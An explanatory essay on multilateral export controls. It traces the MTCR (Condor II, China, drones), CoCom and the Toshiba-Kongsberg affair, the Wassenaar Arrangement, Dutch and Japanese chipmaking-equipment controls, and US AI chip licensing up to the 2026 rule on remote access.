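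### What stopped Condor II

Argentina began its Condor I missile in 1979 with a West German company as the main contractor. It was designed to carry 400 kg over 150 km, below the later threshold in both payload and range. After Argentina lost the Falklands War in 1982, its air force wanted a missile that could reach the islands from the mainland, and it started Condor II, designed to carry 500 kg over 1,000 km. According to NTI, Iraq agreed to provide just over three-quarters of the money, more than $3 billion, and Egypt acted as a go-between. About twenty West European firms contributed, including German, Italian and French companies that worked on guidance and motors.

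The MTCR came too late to stop the factory, which Argentina had finished by 1986. But the engineers still needed foreign help with guidance, which the governments of their main suppliers had now promised to refuse. The guidance system was still causing serious problems when the programme ended without a flight test of the complete missile. This is consistent with the controls having worked, although NTI says only that the agreement "in theory should have" broken up the supply network.

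The project faced other pressures at the same time. In 1988 American prosecutors charged Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born scientist, with conspiring to export missile materials for it. He later admitted illegally exporting 436 pounds of a carbon composite for rocket nozzles. Egypt dropped out in 1989, and so did Iraq, which was short of money after its war with Iran. Argentina had inflation of about 40 per cent a month and could not afford to continue alone. When President Carlos Menem visited Washington that September, American officials told him that Argentina risked losing US credits and funding if it kept the programme.

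Menem overruled his air force, and his government announced in May 1991 that it would dismantle the missile. In February 1993 the United States agreed to allow sales of advanced computers, nuclear technology and aircraft guidance systems to Argentina, which joined the MTCR the same year. Money and direct American pressure seem to have ended the programme, while export controls probably made it slower and more expensive. The MTCR also gave Washington a common rule to cite when it asked allied governments to restrain their companies.

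In October 1991 a British minister told Parliament that Britain had licensed no exports "known to be for the Condor missile programme", according to Hansard (1991), the official record. His answer did not cover goods whose real purpose the exporter had hidden or never learned. Britain had added a catch-all control for missiles just two months earlier, in August.

### China's promises and India's seat

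China promised in 1991 and 1992 to abide by the MTCR guidelines, but the United States imposed sanctions over transfers of M-11 missiles and technology to Pakistan. In October 1994 China agreed to judge missiles by their inherent capability, so it could no longer argue that the M-11's advertised range kept it below the threshold.

The United States could also offer China satellite-launch business, because American-made satellites needed US export licences before Chinese rockets could launch them. In 1998 the Clinton administration encouraged China to join the MTCR and proposed to allow more launches. On 21 November 2000 it agreed to waive missile sanctions and resume processing satellite licences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (2009). In return, China pledged not to help other states acquire missiles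 able to deliver a nuclear warhead, defined by the MTCR's range and payload thresholds. Less than a year later, the United States imposed new sanctions after a Chinese company transferred missile technology to Pakistan.

In August 2002 China published a control list that the Arms Control Association's *China's Export Controls* calls virtually identical to the MTCR's. China applied to join the regime in July 2004. The members discussed the application in Seoul that October without reaching consensus, and an American official told the Arms Control Association, "They're not there yet." In the preceding weeks, the United States had imposed sanctions on eight more Chinese companies. At their next annual meeting, in Madrid in September 2005, the members decided not to consider China's membership.

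Doubts about admitting China were mostly about enforcement. Chinese licensing officials took a narrow technical view of whether an item would end up in a missile, especially for buyers in countries such as Iran. The government relied mainly on foreign intelligence to discover illegal sales, and it published no figures for refusals. Supporters of admission argued that membership would give the United States more knowledge of China's missile programme and more influence over it. But China would also have gained a veto over rule changes and access to other members' information about refusals. American law generally exempts sales licensed by a member's government from missile sanctions, so admission would have weakened the sanctions that had helped to extract China's earlier promises.

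The members did not admit China, but they got it to adopt a licensing law that closely followed their own list, and probably to sell fewer complete missiles. The best-known transfers of M-9 and M-11 missiles date from the early and mid-1990s. Later American complaints mainly concern components and technical help, which are harder to identify and allow buyers to build missiles themselves. In 2020 the State Department still described Chinese entities as the major source of missile-related equipment for programmes in Iran, North Korea, Syria and Pakistan. China seems to have accepted the limit on complete missiles, where a breach was easiest to prove, but done much less to control components and technical help, where compliance depended on a licensing officer's judgement.

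India also began by following the guidelines from outside, as part of the bargain that led to its nuclear waiver, but the members admitted it in June 2016. China, which opposed India's entry to the NSG, had no vote in the MTCR. India kept its own long-range missiles, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation suggests that it may have joined partly to make them look more legitimate. Membership does not entitle a country to buy Category I items, but it did help India's missile industry. Within months, India and Russia agreed to extend the range of BrahMos, a cruise missile they build together, beyond its official 290 km.

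### From missile to fighter jet

The MTCR has always exempted manned aircraft, although a fighter can deliver a nuclear bomb. Drones were not exempt, but this mattered little until some were large enough to cross the Category I threshold. The American MQ-9 Reaper is in Category I, so its export faced the same presumption of denial as that of a ballistic missile.

The United States first tried to change the rule by agreement. In March 2018 it proposed that members treat drones slower than 800 km/h, other than cruise missiles, as Category II. Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary of state responsible for the plan, defended it in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020). By his count, members had discussed it at five meetings of technical experts and two plenaries. Many supported it, but Ford complained of "foot-dragging by some" and hinted that Russia was among them. On 24 July 2020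 the United States adopted the policy on its own.

Ford argued that this was consistent with the guidelines because a presumption is not a prohibition. A good enough reason can overcome the presumption against a sale, he wrote, just as evidence can overcome the presumption of innocence. American officials would still review each export and refuse transfers of production facilities. Ford is right that a presumption can be overcome, but under the guidelines members approve Category I sales only on rare occasions, and the new policy overcame the presumption in advance for a whole class of aircraft. In practice, the United States had changed the threshold for its own exporters after failing to persuade the other members to change it for everyone.

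President Biden kept the 2020 policy. In January 2025 his administration gave officials more discretion to approve Category I exports, including missiles, to certain partners, but kept the strong presumption of denial. The second Trump administration went further on drones. On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports "similar to how it reviews requests to export manned fighter aircraft" (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*).

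This argument differed from Ford's, which accepted that the presumption applied to large drones and explained why slow ones overcame it. By comparing drones to fighters, the department could bypass the presumption and judge sales under its general arms-transfer policy. The MQ-9 Reaper had already qualified for the 2020 exception, but CSIS complains that the State Department's procedures had slowed approvals. Reuters (2025) expected the change to allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9s to Saudi Arabia and to help buyers in the UAE and Eastern Europe.

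### Lost sales and a weaker rule

American officials argued that the old policy no longer kept large drones from spreading. According to Ford, it shut MTCR members out of a growing market while suppliers outside the regime sold to anyone they wished. Those suppliers correspond to the third seller in the supplier game. Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) cites press and expert reports naming China and the UAE, both non-members, as exporters of Category I drones. A UAE official denied in 2018 that the country produced or exported such drones. According to CSIS, Chinese drones come without the restrictions on use that the United States attaches to its own.

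The danger of nuclear delivery may also be smaller than the threshold implies. Some experts feared that buyers would convert drones into cruise missiles, but RAND, an American research organisation, played down this risk in reports from 2014 and 2018.

CSIS also blames the MTCR for Ukraine having Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones rather than American ones when Russia invaded in February 2022. That example is weaker because Turkey is also an MTCR member, and the TB2 carries only about 150 kg, so the presumption of denial that applies to the Reaper does not cover it. An American manufacturer could have offered a drone of that size under case-by-case review.

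Critics of the American policy object mainly to the precedent it sets. In February 2018 Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned that relaxing the rules for drones could legitimise doing the same for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles, which armies were also using more often. The CSIS essay, written after the 2025 decision, uses nearly the same reasoning to support relaxing the rules for missiles. It proposes a presumption of approval for close allies that covers both missiles and drones, and would let the United States help them build missile factories. No administration has adopted this proposal, but a bill in Congress would remove the presumption of denial for NATO members and several other allies.

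As with China's reactor sales to Pakistan, the text of the guidelines did not change. Any of the other 34 members can now compare a large drone to a fighter and sell it to a buyer that Washington distrusts. The policy's defenders could answer that some rivals already sell such drones. That is a fair reason to relax the rule for drones, but a much weaker one for ballistic missiles or the factories that make them, because members still control much of the best technology in those areas.

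### New rules in 2026

In 2026 the United States eased export controls on less capable drones but kept the 500 kg and 300 km threshold. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security allowed exporters to send certain civil drones with a range of at least 300 km to close partners without an individual licence. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements For Certain Civil UAV Exports* (2026) notes that drones meeting the Category I threshold remained ineligible. A rule of 13 August removed national-security controls from many drones that can fly for less than three hours, but Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs* confirms that missile-technology controls still apply to drones with a range of 300 km or more, whatever their payload.

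The UAE gained more under a July rule described in National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE*. It joined a group of countries generally reserved for close American allies, and the bureau lifted several missile-related restrictions on exports to it, although it had not joined the MTCR. The bureau justified the change by citing the UAE's status as a major American defence partner and its promises to protect sensitive technology. The UAE therefore obtained through a bilateral relationship some of the trust that MTCR members are supposed to earn by following common rules.

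In October China revised its own drone controls, citing its non-proliferation obligations. The new rules took effect on 18 November and require licences for drones, engines, autopilots and technology with specified characteristics. Chen (2026) reported in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* that they tighten controls on some higher-risk items and simplify exports of others now common in civilian use. The commerce ministry said it would approve applications that met the requirements, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). China did not announce a presumption of denial.

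## From CoCom's veto to an unpublished deal on chipmaking machines

Machine tools, computers and chipmaking equipment have many ordinary civilian uses, unlike ballistic missiles, and the military advantage they give is a matter of degree. The United States and its allies have coordinated their export licences for such goods in different ways. During the Cold War, each ally could veto the others' sales. From 1996, each government made its own decisions and reported them to the rest. In 2023, three governments reached an understanding on the machines that print advanced chips, but never published it.

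### A veto in Paris

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 and restricted exports to the Soviet bloc and China. It eventually included Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes it as a gentlemen's agreement. The members signed no treaty and had no legal duty to follow the committee's decisions. They kept their lists of nuclear, military and industrial goods secret, so companies had to infer the contents from the control lists their own governments published.

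A company that wanted to sell a listed machine to the Soviet Union applied to its own government. If the government favoured the sale, it asked CoCom for an exception, and every other member had to agree. The members were supposed to decide within eighteen days, with a possible two-week extension. Each government could decide alone on items in the less sensitive half of the industrial list. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States persuaded its partners to stop allowing exceptions for Soviet buyers under the general embargo, according to the National Academies.

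Because the embargo was the default, a single objection could stop a sale. The United States objected most often, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* notes. It could also press allies who disliked the system. The 1951 Battle Act denied American aid to countries that let strategic goods go to the embargoed states, and the United States was the only member that required its allies' companies to get its permission before re-exporting American goods.

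CoCom's secrecy kept sensitive information from Moscow and, in Wrubel's account, protected governments from opposition at home. Kempe and Lachica (1984), in *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc*, reported that its headquarters had no nameplate and no entry in the Paris telephone directory, and that the secrecy also hid the members' quarrels.

It could also hide cheating. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American manufacturer, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then changed its mind because a French company was selling similar presses, and asked CoCom for an exception. The committee turned the request down because France had never admitted to the sales, and Cyril Bath lost the order. Investigators found that the French had exported the presses without consulting CoCom.

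### Propellers for Leningrad

In the early 1980s the Soviet navy wanted quieter submarines. John Walker, an American spying for the Soviet Union, had revealed that the US Navy was tracking its submarines by the noise of their propellers, and a more precisely cut propeller makes less noise. CoCom's rules barred sales to the Soviet bloc of machine tools with three or more independent axes. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four nine-axis milling machines in April 1981 for $17.4 million. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms manufacturer, supplied the computers to guide them.

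Both companies obtained clearance by lying about the goods. Toshiba Machine fitted two-axis controls and told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler model for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. The companies then installed the full controls in the Soviet Union. In *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988), the Tokyo District Court found that Toshiba Machine had exploited the ministry's habit of assuming that application forms were truthful. Licensing had the same weakness in the pressure gauge case, where the decision depended entirely on the exporter's own description.

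Kazuo Kumagai, who ran the Moscow office of a Japanese trading company involved in the deal, told CoCom about the fraud in December 1985. The licensing offices had not discovered it. Japanese officials said Kumagai had first demanded money to keep quiet. Pentagon officials claimed to have pieced the story together from other clues. The Tokyo court accepted that Kumagai had informed CoCom, and found that the people involved then agreed to destroy documents and give the ministry a false report. The public learned of the case only in April 1987, from a Detroit newspaper.

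By then Japanese prosecutors had run out of time to charge anyone with exporting the machines. The court instead convicted Toshiba Machine over twelve cutter heads and some software it had sent in the summer of 1984. It fined the company ¥2 million, about 0.05 per cent of the price of the machines, and gave two managers suspended prison sentences of ten months and a year.

The trade ministry imposed a much heavier penalty by banning the company from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million in sales. Since the contract was worth $17.4 million, even that penalty would deter a company only if it put the chance of discovery above about one in six. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. Japan also raised the maximum prison term from three years to five and planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80, while Norway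 proposed extending its time limit for prosecutions from two years to ten.

CoCom's agreement had no legal force and CoCom could not punish anyone, so the United States added its own penalties. In papers held by the CIA, the State Department argued against mandatory sanctions, saying that cooperation with Japan and Norway was already producing reforms. Congress imposed them anyway. The National Archives' *Executive Order 12661* (1988) sets out three-year bans on federal purchases from the two companies and their parents, with exceptions, and on imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company. Under the U.S. Code's *Multilateral export control violations*, foreign companies that broke CoCom-based rules and substantially strengthened Soviet forces in certain fields faced two to five years of sanctions.

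The penalties did not cover every firm that had made similar sales. The American order named only Japanese and Norwegian companies, but Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. The harm done by the Toshiba machines is uncertain. Estimates of the cost to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, but Toshiba claimed that the Soviet Union already had French equipment, and the Tokyo court saw no proof that the sale had endangered international peace.

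### Sixty days after the sale

CoCom's members relaxed their controls as the Cold War ended and agreed in late 1993 to dissolve the committee. The House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC* recounts that they kept the old controls at their own discretion for more than two years after CoCom closed in March 1994. In July 1996, 33 states adopted the founding text of the Wassenaar Arrangement, named after the Dutch town where they had negotiated it. The arrangement now has 42 members and covers conventional weapons as well as dual-use goods. Russia, formerly CoCom's main target, was a founding member.

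Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Initial Elements* (1996), each decision to sell or refuse is "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". One member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse. If a member approves a licence that another has refused for an essentially identical transaction in the past three years, it must notify all the others, "preferably within 30 days, but no later than within 60 days". It does not have to consult anyone beforehand, whereas members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group should.

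The notice rule applies only to items in the list's sensitive and very sensitive categories. If Italy refuses on 1 March to export a sensitive sonar system, it should tell the other members by 30 April. If Japan approves the same buyer's order on 1 May after reading the notice, it has until 30 June to tell Italy, and by then the buyer may have the sonar.

For the rest of the dual-use list, members report refusals only as totals, twice a year. The suggested contents of these reports include the destination, the type of item and the reason for refusal, but not the buyer's name, so a licensing officer could not use them to recognise a buyer who had been turned down elsewhere.

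The founding text does not explain why the members settled for less than CoCom had required, but the choice is easy to understand. CoCom's members were allies with a common enemy, and most of them depended on American protection. The new arrangement was "not directed against any state or group of states", and its members competed for arms sales. Washington was unlikely to give Moscow a veto over American exports, and European governments no longer had a reason to accept an American veto over their own. France, Russia and Ukraine also recorded that they regarded the common dual-use list only as a reference.

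The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* reports that some members of Congress doubted from early on that the Wassenaar Arrangement could coordinate controls against particular countries, which it was not designed to do. Its members decide by consensus, as CoCom's did, but on the contents of the control list instead of on individual sales. One government could therefore block a sale under CoCom, whereas under Wassenaar it can block a new control, which lets its own exporters and everyone else's go on selling.

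### New controls without Russia

Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has had both a motive and the means to block new controls on technology its army might need. *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Akin, says Russia has consistently vetoed additions to the members' list. A January 2024 European Commission white paper refers only to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies. Outsiders cannot check either account because the members' discussions are confidential. The members still agreed changes to the list in 2024 and 2025, which the EU has since adopted.

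Governments that wanted stricter controls began to introduce them nationally, using similar technical definitions. Britain added quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment to its list in April 2024. The United States followed that September with a comparable rule, which waived its licence requirement for exports to countries with equivalent controls. An ally that adopted the controls could therefore buy the controlled goods more easily, an incentive that the Wassenaar Arrangement doesn't offer.

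Changes to the EU's common list must reflect commitments that its member states have accepted in the supplier groups or under treaties, so a Russian objection in Vienna could keep an item out of European law. To get around this, the member states confirmed on 23 May 2025 that they had accepted commitments on the blocked items, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The Commission used these commitments to create a separate series of EU-only entries. The member states accepted further commitments on 15 April 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* reports that the Commission describes the additional commitments as ones accepted "within the Wassenaar Arrangement", although the arrangement as a whole had not adopted them.

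The EU's latest list took effect on 20 November 2026. It covers more chipmaking equipment and some less powerful data-centre chips that the EU did not previously control. A chip in this new band needs a licence if its performance score, divided by the relevant area of silicon in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. For example, a chip that scores 4,000 on 600 square millimetres needs a licence because its ratio is 6.67. With the same score on 800 square millimetres, the ratio would be 5.0, below the threshold. The 5.92 figure first appeared in American rules in 2023. According to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026), Norway is likely to copy the EU's additions.

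These parallel controls have reduced Russia's ability to hold back its rivals' licensing laws. But a manufacturer in a Wassenaar country that has not copied them can still export the same goods freely. Russia can also keep blocking additions to the common list at the annual plenary, so the gap between that list and the national ones is likely to grow.

### A licence that ran out

Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon by shining light through a patterned mask. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which chipmakers need to print the finest patterns efficiently. ASML and Nikon of Japan both make an older type, immersion machines, which focus deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through water.

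The Wassenaar list treats the two types differently. It covers any machine whose light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, which includes EUV machines at 13.5. It also covers a machine with a minimum feature size of 45 nanometres or less, calculated as

0.35 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture,

where numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. An immersion machine has a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, so it comes out at 50 nanometres, just outside the list. In practice, engineers can print much finer patterns with it by exposing the same silicon several times. An export licence for an EUV machine was therefore an ordinary application of the shared list, but controls on immersion machines needed new national rules.

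The Dutch government licensed ASML to send an EUV machine to a Chinese customer in 2018. The licence expired in mid-2019 and the government did not renew it. ASML said it had applied for a new one and was waiting. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials had lobbied the Dutch government to stop the sale. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), drawing on the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, also says the Dutch government acted under heavy American pressure. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. A government that leaves an application unanswered can stop a sale without a formal refusal, which it would have to defend in public and report to other Wassenaar members.

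### The understanding of January 2023

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China and barred Americans from helping to run certain Chinese chip factories. The rules put American toolmakers at a disadvantage unless their Dutch and Japanese competitors faced similar limits. On 27 January 2023 news organisations reported that officials from the three countries had agreed in Washington that the Netherlands and Japan would adopt some of the American restrictions, including limits on immersion machines.

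The governments published no text. ASML said two days later that it understood they had made progress towards an agreement on advanced chipmaking technology, including advanced lithography tools, but it did not say which machines. The statement is good evidence that a deal existed, but it contains little about the terms. The national licence rules that followed are public.

| In force | Government | Exports that need a licence |
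|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | More advanced immersion machines and some other tools |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Two older immersion models |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | Certain measuring and inspection equipment |

The Dutch trade minister announced the first Dutch rule in a letter to parliament that named neither China nor ASML, and the Japanese government said that its measures did not target any particular country. The Dutch rules of 2024 and 2025 let ASML apply for licences to the Dutch government instead of the American one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment*. When the United States extended its controls to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan.

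Because the deal was private, each government could present its controls as its own decision about national security. This probably made the controls easier to defend at home and gave China less reason to single out one country for retaliation, though China still protested against the Dutch controls. A public agreement naming China might also have taken longer to negotiate, or failed.

But the governments introduced their rules at different times and with different scope, and Chinese chipmakers had months to buy machines before each restriction took effect. In the third quarter of 2024, China accounted for about half of ASML's sales. IO+ reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 are now thought to be running in the country. Some help to make Huawei's AI chips. These purchases also had causes other than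 poor coordination, including China's large investment in less advanced chips.

### Who may repair the machines

A lithography machine needs regular maintenance, spare parts and software updates. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the United States bars its toolmakers from providing these at the most advanced Chinese factories, but the Netherlands and Japan still allow their companies to service machines installed there, even models they can no longer sell to China.

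The terms of the 2023 understanding are secret, so nobody outside the three governments can tell whether continued servicing breaks it. If the governments agreed to stop servicing, the Netherlands and Japan have not kept their word. If the understanding does not cover servicing, the United States is now asking for a new concession. CoCom was also secretive, but a member could challenge another's sale in committee. No such procedure is known for the 2023 understanding.

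In April 2026, American legislators from both parties, impatient with this arrangement, introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes an amended version that would ban exports of immersion machines to all of China and name five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Licence applications to supply those companies' factories with equipment, spare parts or servicing would face a presumption of denial.

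The American government would have 150 days to persuade the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers to adopt equivalent rules. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, reports that the Senate version allows a conditional extension of up to 90 days. If diplomacy failed and further delay would materially harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain foreign suppliers by claiming jurisdiction over foreign machines that contain American technology. The threat is credible because ASML's light sources come from its subsidiary in San Diego.

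Supporters can point out that the allies have had more than three years to close the servicing gap. Unlike a sales ban, a servicing ban would also affect machines China has already bought. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) suggests that without ASML's maintenance, the output of Chinese factories would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months. Opponents reply that Chinese engineers would learn to repair and copy the machines, and ASML's finance chief has warned that the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology. Both predictions could be right, with output falling first and Chinese suppliers becoming more capable later.

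The Dutch government calls the bill's extraterritorial reach unacceptable and prefers to judge exports case by case. ASML also has a lot of sales to lose in China, which it expects to provide about 20 per cent of its total in 2026, down from 29.1 per cent in 2025. The Dutch complaint of unfairness has some merit, since the United States has let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China while pressing the Netherlands to stop repairs to the machines that make them. China has also made compliance riskier by issuing decrees this year that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions.

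As with the Battle Act and the Toshiba sanctions, Congress would be using American law to make allies meet a standard that no treaty requires. That worked fairly well when the allies shared most American fears about the Soviet Union. The Netherlands and Japan are less convinced about China, and an ally that follows American rules under threat has little reason to report evasion or propose new controls.

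The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved the bill, and its sponsors want to attach it to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress nearly always passes. On 25 November the office of Senator Pete Ricketts, a lead sponsor, said it expected this. The same day, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government was focused on stopping the bill from passing.

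## AI chips: licences from 2022 to the remote-access rule of 2026

The United States needed much less help from other governments to restrict AI chips than it had needed from the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking machines. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips used to train large AI models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims jurisdiction over chips made abroad with American technology. In the supplier game, the United States was nearly a sole seller, so it began requiring export licences for AI chips without first seeking commitments from other governments, and no supplier group has agreed to refuse them to China.

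### What each rule changed, from 2022 to May 2026

On 7 October 2022 BIS began to require a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips and computers containing them, with a presumption of denial. BIS pointed to China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, under which civilian companies share technology with the armed forces. If any chip sold to a Chinese company might reach the armed forces, a licensing officer can't approve the civilian buyers and refuse only the army. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes the aim more bluntly, as an attempt to "strangle" the Chinese AI industry.

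The first control covered only chips that were fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia kept the calculating speed, reduced the data-exchange speed, and legally sold the resulting A800 and H800 to China. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* adds that BIS had underestimated how much a developer could do with many weaker chips.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of data exchange and relied on total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

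1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

It performs about half as many 16-bit operations, so the score comes out the same. According to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), the strictest entry covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92, the ratio the EU later copied.

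Under the same package, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), exporters needed a licence from 17 November 2023 to sell the chips to a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Until then, a Chinese internet company could have had its Singapore subsidiary buy them. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists more than forty destinations for which exporters now needed a licence whoever the buyer was. The list includes Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Vietnam, but not Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia or Thailand. Officials would presume approval for listed destinations not under an arms embargo, unless the buyer was Chinese.

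The Biden administration's last step, in January 2025, was BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which would have required licences almost everywhere. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy more or less freely, embargoed countries could buy almost nothing, and each country in between had a quota of about 50,000 H100s up to 2027. Each year, a customer in the middle tier could buy chips totalling 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence. The rule also controlled the weights of some AI models.

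Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier. The American chipmakers' trade body, SIA (2025), objected that the quotas would restrict mainstream products for consumers as well as data centres. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, BIS announced that it would not enforce them, but the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months.

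The second Trump administration then slightly loosened the limits on chip exports to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January 2026, moved some chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip had to have a TPP below 21,000, which included Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more memory, but excluded the newer Blackwell chips.

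According to the law firm Pillsbury, the conditions require an independent American laboratory to test samples of each batch and the buyer to have procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. Exports of a product to China and Macau also can't exceed half of what the supplier has shipped for use in the United States, so the cap rises as American customers buy more H200s.

When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, some companies were unsure whether the headquarters test of 2023 still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in guidance issued on 31 May 2026 that the test still applied, including to Chinese subsidiaries in other countries.

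### Renting chips abroad

None of these rules clearly stopped a Chinese company from renting chips. A developer in Shenzhen could send code and data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there on Blackwell chips and download it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

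Chinese companies turned to remote access early. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. As direct sales to China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

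The House passed a bill on 12 January 2026 that would give BIS authority over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Before the bill became law, the administration announced an interim final rule on 15 November. The rule took effect four days later.

BIS, which now has to decide applications under the rule, described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. WilmerHale reads the wording as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

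### The limit of 758 chips

The main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to one if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Companies from Macau and the other embargoed countries count too, and so do their foreign subsidiaries. Measured in H100s, the threshold is

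12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96,

so the 758th chip crosses it. National Law Review works out the equivalent for newer hardware.

| Hardware | TPP of each unit | Units needed to cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This is a small installation by industry standards. 758 H100s fill 95 servers and draw about a megawatt, whereas in May 2025 BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. It could still train a large model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. The same job would take 757 H100s about 3,680 hours, or five months.

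The threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. A digital link is enough to connect them, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing its chips between two linked buildings. But a Chinese company that rents 700 chips from each of five unrelated operators, and runs a separate job on each operator's chips, would seem to stay below the threshold everywhere.

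Suppose a data centre in Japan owns 1,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to a Chinese games company. The rented chips total 11.1 million TPP, so the operator needs no licence. Six months later it wants to rent another 60 to the Hong Kong branch of a Chinese bank. That would raise the total to 12.03 million, so the operator needs American permission before it gives the bank access, even though no chip has moved. National Law Review (2026) confirms that chips already installed can become subject to the requirement in this way. Suppliers must warn buyers about this when they deliver chips without a licence.

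Suppliers must also obtain evidence of how a data centre checks its tenants, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale.

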